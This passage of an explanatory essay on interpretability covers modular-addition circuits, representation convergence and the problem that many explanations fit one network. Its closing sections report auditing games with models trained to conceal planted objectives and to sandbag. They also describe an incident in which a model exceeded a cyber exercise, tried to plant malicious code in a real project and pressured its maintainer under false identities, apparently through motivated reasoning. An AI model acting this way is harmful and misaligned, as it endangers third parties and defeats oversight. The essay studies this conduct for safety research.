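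Both procedures begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a clock face the numbers are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

- The clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. A network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and it has to multiply these to add the angles, because cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
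- The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer. A network can do the doubling without multiplying its inputs together, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

| Pair | Answer | Angle of midpoint | Doubled angle | Distance from centre |
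|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 30° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 30° | 0.26 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | 195° | 390°, or 30° | 0.71 |
| 9 and 3 | 12 | none | none | 0 |

The pizza algorithm has trouble with the last pair because 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A circle of 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult. The networks reduce this problem by using several circles, with the numbers in different orders. One pizza network was right 32.8 per cent of the time with a single circle, 91.4 per cent with three and always with six.

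Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the procedures apart. The first looks at the score a network gives to each possible answer. If the inputs are at angles A and B and a candidate answer is at C, the scores on one circle are

clock: cos(A + B − C)

pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C).

The clock algorithm always gives the right answer a score of 1. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because the score shrinks as the midpoint approaches the centre. The second measurement is how much the score changes when one input is moved slightly. The pizza algorithm depends only on the midpoint, so moving either input has the same effect. On a measure of this symmetry, one network scored 99 per cent and the other 33 per cent.

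Both networks had perfect accuracy, so they are behaviour-equivalent if the output is only the chosen answer, but not if it includes the scores or the probabilities computed from them.

The more freely a network's design let it vary the attention it gave to each input, the more it tended towards the clock procedure rather than the pizza. Many networks used neither. Among accurate networks, 34 per cent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, compared with between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others used arrangements such as lines and more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

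Later researchers have questioned whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network as following an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and of 3 when divided by 5, although each remainder alone allows several evenly spaced numbers. In the trained networks, each group of units favours answers at roughly even intervals, about four apart in one group, and the groups together single out one answer.

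Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined groups of units instead of one unit at a time. They found that the signals entering the first layer of units after the attention step formed the same disc in both kinds of network, including the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. Adding two positions on a circle produces such a disc, so the supposed clock network also works with something like midpoints. They conclude that the clock algorithm as originally described is possible in principle but does not arise naturally in practice. Over hundreds of training runs, the differences between the two designs' results were small but statistically significant. A design that received the two positions side by side, without adding them, formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja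 and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened version of the torus.

This work removes the main reason to think that the two networks add in fundamentally different ways. Their scores still respond differently to small changes in the inputs, so the networks are not identical. Researchers now disagree about whether such differences amount to two algorithms or two versions of one. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites the original result as evidence that one task can have several solutions, and also cites the unified account.

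### Two drawings of a skull

Differences inside a network can matter even if its outputs are perfect, because they affect what happens when someone changes the network. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied this with networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, which makes its behaviour easy to see. The researchers could also plot each hidden unit's activation at every pixel as a picture.

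One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site displayed 15 pictures, a visitor chose favourites, and a program randomly altered the networks that drew them to produce the next generation. After many generations, one of the pictures was a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in a standard layered form without changing its computation. They then gave a second network the same layout but random weights. They trained it by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors, until it drew the same skull.

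The training used all 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 image. Kumar and colleagues describe the two skulls as effectively identical, citing the pictures and curves of the average squared error falling during training. The networks therefore agree on every input in the grid, apart from small errors. The evidence doesn't cover positions between the pixels, although both networks can produce images at any resolution. The networks are close to test-equivalent on an unusually complete test, but nobody has shown that they are behaviour-equivalent.

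The two networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and the symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing one weight in the evolved network might open the mouth or close one eye, whereas changing one in the trained network distorted the skull in ways that made no sense. Evolved and trained networks that drew a butterfly and an apple differed in similar ways. For example, one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side without changing the rest of the apple.

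Two formulas for a symmetrical pattern show how networks can give the same answers in different ways. Suppose one network computes w × |x| and another computes a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x), and all three weights are 1. Both return 3 for the inputs 3 and −3. If w rises to 1.5, the first network returns 4.5 for both inputs and the pattern stays symmetrical. If a rises to 1.5, the second network returns 4.5 for the input 3 but still returns 3 for −3. The second network's pattern is symmetrical only when a and b are equal, whereas the first uses a single weight for both sides.

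Kumar and colleagues call the second sort of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They considered the objection that the trained network might look just as orderly if they examined combinations of units instead of single ones. Choosing combinations by a standard statistical method made the patterns only slightly tidier. Changing many weights at once in random directions still distorted the trained network's skull, while the evolved network's skull changed in an orderly way. These results make the objection less likely to be right, but some other combination of units could still reveal the same order.

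They also suggest that large language models may have the same defect, and that it could limit how well these models learn and handle unfamiliar problems. The evidence for this is much weaker. In one example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. These outputs differ, so they may reveal separate mechanisms for addition, but the example does not show separate mechanisms producing the same outputs.

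The comparison with Picbreeder may also exaggerate how unusual the trained network is. Picbreeder altered weights at random in every generation, and visitors kept the results they liked, so networks that changed in attractive ways had an advantage. Gradient descent rewarded only a match with the finished picture. A language model is also far too small to work as a lookup table, so it is under more pressure than a skull-drawing network to reuse its parts. It could still have two or three separate ways of adding, so the question remains open for large models.

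### Kinds of sycophancy in one model

A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with users at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, asked whether sycophancy is one tendency or several. They proposed three kinds, in which a model agrees in order to keep relations warm, win approval or avoid conflict. They gave Google's language model Gemma-2 948 situations involving social pressure. They presented each situation four times, instructing the model to play a character of each kind once and a neutral character once.

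From layer 14 onwards, a simple classifier could identify the kind of sycophancy from the model's activations with 100 per cent accuracy. Another language model, which judged only the text of the replies, was right 57.8 per cent of the time. It recognised 72 per cent of the approval-seeking replies and 48.6 per cent of the warm ones, but only 18.7 per cent of the conflict-avoiding ones, about what it would get by guessing among its five labels. In most of the conflict-avoiding cases, then, the activations indicated conflict avoidance but the reply read like something else.

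This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model had received different instructions in each case and the classifier may simply have detected traces of them in the activations. Jain and colleagues ran a second experiment in which only the situation suggested a kind of sycophancy, and a classifier was still 96.7 per cent accurate at layer 18. But the situations were also worded differently, so a better test is to train a classifier on one set of prompts and apply it to the other. This classifier was 81.7 per cent accurate after a correction for a constant difference between the two sets, which suggests that the activations have something in common beyond the wording.

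The researchers also intervened on the activations. Adding the pattern for approval-seeking to a neutral run produced 98 per cent of the corresponding change in behaviour, compared with 86 per cent for warmth and 40 per cent for conflict avoidance. Removing the patterns from sycophantic runs had less than 7 per cent of the greatest possible effect, so the model could evidently produce its replies without them. The patterns can influence the replies but may not normally cause them.

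This study compared one model with itself on different inputs, rather than two models with equal outputs, and the model's replies were similar but distinguishable. The study supports the more limited conclusion that a single sycophancy score can combine cases that differ internally, which matters if those cases need different remedies.

### Whether capable models converge

Other evidence suggests that networks become more alike internally as they improve. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different training objectives and learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. If this is right, large internal differences between equally capable models should become rarer.

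Some of the evidence comes from checking whether two models treat the same items as similar. Suppose researchers have a thousand photographs with captions. For a photograph of a beach, they list the ten other photographs whose activations in a vision model are most similar to its own. They then list the ten other captions whose activations in a language model are most similar to those of the beach caption. If three of these captions belong to photographs on the first list, the overlap is 30 per cent. Huh and colleagues found that the average overlap grew as the models became more capable. Other measures compare the distances or similarities between all the items.

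Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of these scores rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, an article from her university, EPFL, Maria Brbić asks why a measure should find any similarity between two random networks that have never seen data. One reason scores rise with size is that wider networks represent each item with more numbers, which raises some scores by chance. Another is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models give them more chances to find a high score.

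To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairs, so that photographs no longer went with their own captions, and recalculated the scores. They counted only similarity above a level that shuffled pairs rarely reached. After this correction, the overlap between neighbours remained, but the convergence in global measures largely disappeared. In place of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, they propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which is that models converge on which items are close together but not on the distances between them.

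Two later papers complicate this conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares minimum spanning trees, which are the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. It finds that models' trees also agree more as capacity grows, so convergence is not purely local. However, the trend weakens when link lengths must match too. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that every such tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of those the trees shared, so the tree comparison mostly repeats the neighbour comparison.

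Shi and colleagues also found that correcting for the search over layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 with model size into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, with the original preparation of the data, the corrected trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. As of October 2026, agreement about close neighbours was therefore much better established than agreement about the overall arrangement.

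None of these comparisons required the models to give the same outputs, which a vision model and a language model could hardly do. They also measure what the activations have in common, not how the models use them. For example, one model might place "cat" at a distance of 1 from "dog" and 3 from "car", while another places it at distances of 1 and 8. Both have "dog" as the nearest neighbour of "cat", but a later step that groups everything within a distance of 5 would put cats and cars together only in the first model. Even models whose representations match completely could use different mechanisms, as the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied illustrate.

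## How far evidence from inside a model fixes its grounds

To compare the mechanisms of two networks, an investigator must find out what each mechanism is. Researchers can test whether recording and changing any activation in a network is enough to establish how it works. They can do this in very small networks, where they can list every explanation of a certain kind and count how many pass the usual tests.

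### One logic gate, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits, a and b, is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is to compute "a or b" and rule out the case where both are 1. Another is to accept either "a but not b" or "b but not a". The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers looked for explanations of it in two ways.

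- Starting from the network, they listed its circuits, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to assign a logic gate to each unit in a way that fitted its activations.
- Starting from an algorithm, they looked for groups of units that could hold its intermediate values, and kept those that passed every interchange intervention.

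Researchers found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 places in the network where they fit, including some for each algorithm.

A smaller network, invented for illustration, shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its hidden units compute u = max(0, a + b) and v = max(0, 2a + 2b − 1), and its output is 3u − 2v.

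| Inputs a and b | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of them 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

We must decide which of a unit's three activations count as "on" before we can read it as a logic gate. The unit computes "or" if any activation above zero counts, but "and" if only the highest does. We can therefore read u as "or" and v as "and", or the other way round. In both cases the output is on when "or" is on and "and" is off, which is XOR. Both interpretations fit every recording, although they put the gates in opposite units.

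A swap can distinguish the two readings of u. Suppose we run the network with both inputs at 1, but give u the value 0 that it has when both inputs are 0. The output is 3 × 0 − 2 × 3 = −6, which we can count as off. If u is "or", the swap turns "or" off, so the output should be off. If u is "and", the swap turns "and" off but leaves "or" on, so the output should be on. The result therefore supports reading u as "or". Méloux and colleagues checked their 45,543 interpretations only against recordings, so swaps might have eliminated many of them. But the 159 placements had already passed swap tests.

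The test for circuits is also rather weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is on. Unit A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does unit B alone. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size. An experimenter can learn more by changing one unit at a time. If they switch A off in the full network, B still carries the input to the output, but the circuit that contains only A stops working. Only the circuit with both units responds as the network does.

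Méloux and colleagues repeated their search in other networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, presumably because it left fewer spare units. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

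These networks have far more capacity than their tasks require, so the counts may be a poor guide to language models. But language models can have alternative circuits too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

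### When the map does the work

A network may spread an intermediate value over many units, each of which also helps to carry other values. Researchers therefore often translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap the value of one coordinate, and translate the result back. The translation is called an alignment map, and the algorithm the network appears to follow can depend on which map they choose.

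The left-first network stores s = x + y and then adds z. Suppose the same layer also holds a copy of x that has no effect on the output. On the input (1, 2, 3), the layer holds s = 3, x = 1 and z = 3. An experimenter can also describe the layer by x, z and a new coordinate, t = s − x + z. On ordinary inputs, t equals y + z, the sum the right-first network would store.

The experimenter tests whether the network uses t by taking its value from the donor input (4, 5, 7):

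1. The donor's value of t is 12, and the base's is 5.
2. The experimenter replaces 5 with 12 and leaves x and z at 1 and 3.
3. Translating back gives s = t + x − z = 12 + 1 − 3 = 10.
4. The network adds z and returns 13.

This matches the right-first algorithm's prediction for every base and donor. A network that adds x and y first therefore passes every such test for adding y and z first. This is possible because the map uses the idle copy of x to calculate how much to change s.

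Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, the same can happen for nearly any network and any algorithm that solves its task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
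- The network has enough layers and units to give each step of the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The proof relies on the fact that if a layer preserves the whole input, any intermediate value of any algorithm can be computed from it. The map can match the layer's states to those values. When a swap requires a different output, the map can use a state that makes the rest of the network produce it. The map may need as much detail as a lookup table, and the proof doesn't show that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

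The theorem does not cover networks that cannot do the task, but Sutter and colleagues found in experiments that the flexible maps they trained worked even for these. They used the task about Mary and John and an algorithm that first notes the order in which the names appear. With the most flexible maps, language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. Another model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. A perfect score therefore can't establish that a network follows an algorithm unless there is some limit on the map.

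### Whether a rock computes

Philosophers met a similar problem long before anyone trained such maps. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system goes through the steps of every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. A finite automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to a rule. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes John Searle's version of the claim, that any sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description.

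Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states in four seconds. If we call the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth states "B", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. But nothing about the rock limited our choice of labels, so we could equally well have labelled the same four states A, A, B, B.

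David Chalmers replied that real implementation requires the right counterfactual behaviour. An automaton's rule covers cases that don't arise on a particular run, such as someone pressing a button while the automaton is in state A. The labels match what the rock did, but they give no reason to think that the rock would have followed the rule if someone had pressed the button. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that Chalmers also required the system to have separate parts whose causal relations match those between the automaton's parts.

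This reply deals with the simple rock. But an interchange intervention is already a counterfactual test, since it shows what the network would do if an intermediate value were different. Sutter and colleagues show that networks can pass such tests for algorithms they were never trained to follow. Putnam's defenders have a similar answer to Chalmers. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Putnam argued that a mapping can reproduce even the full counterfactual structure if people may define physical states however they like, such as "the first state or the third".

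The theorem about networks is still much weaker than Putnam's claim. It covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network, and it requires each layer to preserve the whole input. A rock that reacts the same way to every question meets neither condition.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) gives a version of Chalmers's reply that emphasises physical organisation. If an algorithm has a variable that one can change, a system that implements it must be built so that the system's own workings update that variable. An arbitrary assignment of labels doesn't meet this condition. Geiger and colleagues make the choice of states explicit by defining implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. On their account, the claim "this network implements the right-first algorithm" is incomplete until someone specifies which translations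 are allowed.

### What experiments leave out

In practice, investigators sometimes can't record every unit. He and colleagues considered a noisy parity network of four units in which one unit goes unrecorded. Because the units make mistakes independently, the hidden unit's reliability doesn't affect recordings of the other three after one update. If the three recorded units are each correct about 82 per cent of the time, the network's integrated information could be as low as 0 or as high as 1.13 bits. A valid 95 per cent interval must therefore be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, whatever the sample size, even though no four-unit network can exceed 1.21 bits.

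That example is unusually bad, because the value of 1.13 bits occurs only if all four units are exactly equally reliable. Without that case, the minimum width is 0.94 bits. If the recorded units are correct 78, 80 and 83 per cent of the time, and the hidden unit doesn't exactly match any of them, the minimum width is about 0.30 bits. The limit also applies only to recordings made after a single update. If the starting state is known, recordings after a second update would reveal the hidden unit's reliability.

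Interventions can put a network into states it never enters on its own, which can make their results misleading. The swap used to identify u as the "or" unit produced such a state, since no input gives u = 0 and v = 3. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15, which takes a network much further from its usual states.

Conversely, probes may miss information that is there. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 or −1, and the network uses the fact that they match. A probe that adds up weighted activations can't detect this, because no weighted sum is higher for both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) than for both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A probe that multiplies the two activations would detect it.

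In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a language model represents the path it does not choose. The model had to choose a route through a small symbolic environment, and Sion used a probe to try to identify an unchosen continuation from activations recorded before the answer. The probe did not meet the criterion for success that Sion had set in advance. It was correct on 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs of cases, compared with 19.5 per cent for a method that used only the text and the model's choice. In a later experiment with better controls, a probe was 52.1 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

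Sion does not conclude that the model ignored the other path, because the probe may have been applied in the wrong place or designed for the wrong kind of encoding. A successful probe would have been ambiguous too, because in an earlier version of the task, knowing the chosen path could be enough to work out the unchosen one by elimination.

Some differences may be hidden on purpose. Results in cryptography show that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant a difference that no efficient test will detect, even if the tester has full access to the weights.

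### Narrowing the choice

Researchers can reduce the number of explanations by restricting the permitted maps. Many allow only linear maps, and often only rotations. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Researchers could not find the steps of the obvious algorithm in any groups of units, but a rotation of the activations revealed them. The map that made the left-first network look right-first is linear, so allowing only linear maps would not exclude it. Allowing only rotations would, because no rotation of the three stored numbers gives the same result.

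A restriction can also exclude a correct explanation. Some small recurrent networks that repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern of activations and the symbol's place in the sequence in the pattern's size. A search limited to linear maps would miss this. Sutter and colleagues found that the success of linear maps tracked their language model's ability more closely than the success of flexible maps did, but they admit they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on that basis.

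Another way is to require a map to succeed on new interventions. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general method. This test works well for detecting maps that resemble lookup tables, but it doesn't rule out the map in the adding example, which makes the right prediction for every set of numbers.

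Simplicity is a natural way to choose between explanations that pass the same tests, but Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different explanation just because it involves one more unit.

Simplicity does help to make sense of mistakes. Suppose a network checks whether two shapes match and gets one pair wrong. An algorithm with a special exception for that pair fits the network perfectly, while the rule "check whether the shapes match" fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can say the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer the simpler rule, because on the more accurate description the network did exactly what its algorithm required.

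Another option is to accept several explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations depend on a chosen level of abstraction, so a single circuit must have more than one. At one extreme, a complete description of a circuit is a perfectly accurate interpretation of it, but not a useful one. The choice of level also affects what an explanation is good for. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components varied little between inputs to the same task, but also overlapped heavily between unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between inputs.

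This tolerance is reasonable when one explanation summarises another, as "adds three numbers" summarises "adds x and y, then adds z". It doesn't resolve the XOR case, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and at the same level, and these disagreed about which gates the network used or where in the network they were.

### Rival grounds or one mechanism

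Two explanations are rivals if they predict different results for some intervention on the same parts. The interpretations of u as "or" and as "and" are rivals, and a swap counts against one of them. In the network with two copies of its input, "A carries the input" and "B carries the input" are both true. Either claim becomes false if someone adds that the other unit does nothing. Different circuits can therefore be rival accounts of an output's grounds, or incomplete accounts that can be combined.

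Evidence from language models suggests that different circuits are sometimes neither of these. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They drew the tokens from one of four bands, ranging from rare to common, or from a mixture. For each of these five conditions, they ran an automatic circuit search three times in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits. The search goes through a model's connections one by one and removes those that make little difference.

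The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but this may not mean that the models handled these tokens differently. The connections found with one band also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance, and activations could be swapped between bands without disrupting the copying. Even repeated searches with tokens from the same band gave different circuits. When several connections can do the same job, small differences in the data may determine which ones the search keeps.

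A method that never found a difference would give the same result, so Makou and colleagues also trained small models on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from memory. Six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the method detected the difference. It could still have missed very small differences in the copying task, or differences inside a single component.

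A circuit's test results also depend on which connections researchers keep. If they keep every connection that leaves a selected component, instead of only those the search selected, the circuit's accuracy can appear up to 85 percentage points higher. The extra connections can also hide the differences between circuits.

Some disagreements between circuits are less harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when they look for a circuit, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable in function. Different wiring diagrams don't settle whether two circuits do the same job, so investigators have to check this before treating them as one mechanism or two.

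The adding network is harder to classify. Its left-first and right-first descriptions can be translated into each other, as Anderson's theories of mental imagery could, so both predict the same result for every change to the layer's three numbers. By the test of interventions, they therefore describe the same mechanism, and they differ only in what counts as changing one variable while leaving the others alone.

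There is still a reason to prefer the left-first description. If an engineer deletes the idle copy of x, the network produces the same outputs with the same remaining parts. The layer still stores x + y, but nobody can recover y + z from it, because s and z alone do not determine y + z. The right-first description therefore depended on a part that contributed nothing to the output, and a ground should contain only what helps to produce the fact it explains.

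Deleting idle parts won't always leave a single description. Two descriptions may involve the same working parts and imply the same result for every change to them, just as "triangle" and "trilateral" apply to the same closed figures. Whether such descriptions could still give different grounds depends on whether hyperintensional distinctions are in the world or only in how we represent it, and further experiments on the network would not settle that.

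## Audits and incident investigations of language models

Investigators of a large language model usually have a record of what the model did and several explanations that fit the record but predict different behaviour in other situations. They seldom have to choose between two descriptions that fit the same internal mechanisms equally well. Their ability to find the right explanation is easiest to judge when someone already knows the answer.

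### Audits with a planted answer

In an auditing game, some researchers give a model a hidden objective or habit, and other people try to identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had learned to seek high ratings from the automatic system that graded it, even where the ratings were mistaken. They had also trained the model to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and between them they searched the data, tried unusual prompts and examined activations. The fourth team could only query the model. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the game doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed, and a team might have found the objective just by reading the data.

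People can search a model for a planted habit only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench instead uses an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which starts each investigation with no memory of earlier ones. It investigates 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted habits, such as flattering every user or criticising proposed laws on AI. The researchers planted each habit in some versions by training on conversations that displayed it, and in others by training on fictional documents that described it. They also used two methods of training the models not to disclose their habits.

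The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the habit.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
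| Prefilling, with a helper | The investigator chooses the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool adds a pattern linked with honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools read only outputs. They used a helper, another language model that wrote many varied prompts, and without it they did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator often failed to use the tools well, and it never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

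These tools are behavioural tests, but they use inputs that users can't supply through an ordinary chat window. Two models might give the same responses to every message a customer could send and still differ when an auditor removes the chat format.

Internal tools helped with some models. The investigator found a planted scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs by chatting with one version of the model. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the output-only tools. No internal tool helped to find another planted habit, giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. User sampling exposed this habit in nearly every run on two of the models, because the users these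 models invented often claimed to work at Anthropic.

No tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned their habits from conversations and had received the stronger training against confession. Honesty steering generally did harm because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then pursued these false leads.

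Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence but chose the wrong explanation. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and this was clear from summaries of its conversations. The investigator mistook this for sycophancy. It could have tested that explanation by checking whether the enthusiasm also grew when the user expressed no opinion to agree with.

The success of output-only tools in AuditBench is weak evidence about how well they reveal internal grounds. The investigator had to name what a model does, and every planted habit shows up in some output, so suitable prompts can reveal it. Internal evidence has been more useful in other auditing games. Sheshadri and colleagues mention one in which queries alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability. They also cite Julian Minder and colleagues, whose AI agent compared a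 model's activations before and after extra training and identified the subject of that training more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. However, training that plants a habit in this way may leave unusually clear traces, and habits that emerge during ordinary training may be harder to find by any method.

### Replaying an incident

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the tests allowed access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to show what the models could do. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, went beyond the exercise by trying to get malicious code into a real software project and using false identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment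 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

While it was attacking, the model wrote that the maintainer was a simulated part of the exercise. At least four explanations are possible:

- It made a reasonable mistake, because the evidence it had pointed to a simulation.
- It assumes that it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure, perhaps because so much of its training took place in one.
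- It reached this conclusion because the conclusion allowed it to carry on with the task.
- It would have attacked whatever it concluded about the maintainer.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas by replaying the incident with altered information. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and inserted as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real. In some replays, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program invented the results of its actions. In others, they asked it about the maintainer.

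An instruction changed Mythos 5's behaviour far more than added facts did. With about four added facts, it answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added, it attacked in three of 25 replays.

This is strong evidence against the explanation that the model made a reasonable mistake. If the attack had depended on the belief that the maintainer was simulated, information that changed that belief should have made attacks rarer. But the model's answers to questions don't establish what it represented during the attack, because it may treat the maintainer as real when asked and as simulated while working on a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult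 tasks. The replays were also simulations, so a model that noticed this would have been right to doubt that the maintainer was real.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in three models.

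The researchers also examined the models' arguments and listed 15 kinds that don't support the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would keep the same instructions. Mythos 5 gave more of these bad arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the clearly invalid arguments favoured a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, meaning that the usefulness of a conclusion influenced whether the model reached it.

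The bad arguments all concluded that the maintainer was simulated, but this is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems. The maintainer was real, so good arguments were available for that conclusion, and arguments for the opposite were likely to be bad. A general habit of assuming simulations would also have led to the same convenient conclusion. A different scenario could separate these two explanations. If the rules allowed a model to use some tool only on real systems, motivated reasoning should make it too ready to call a system real, while a habit of assuming simulations should still make it too ready to call the system simulated.

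### Equal scores in a larger test

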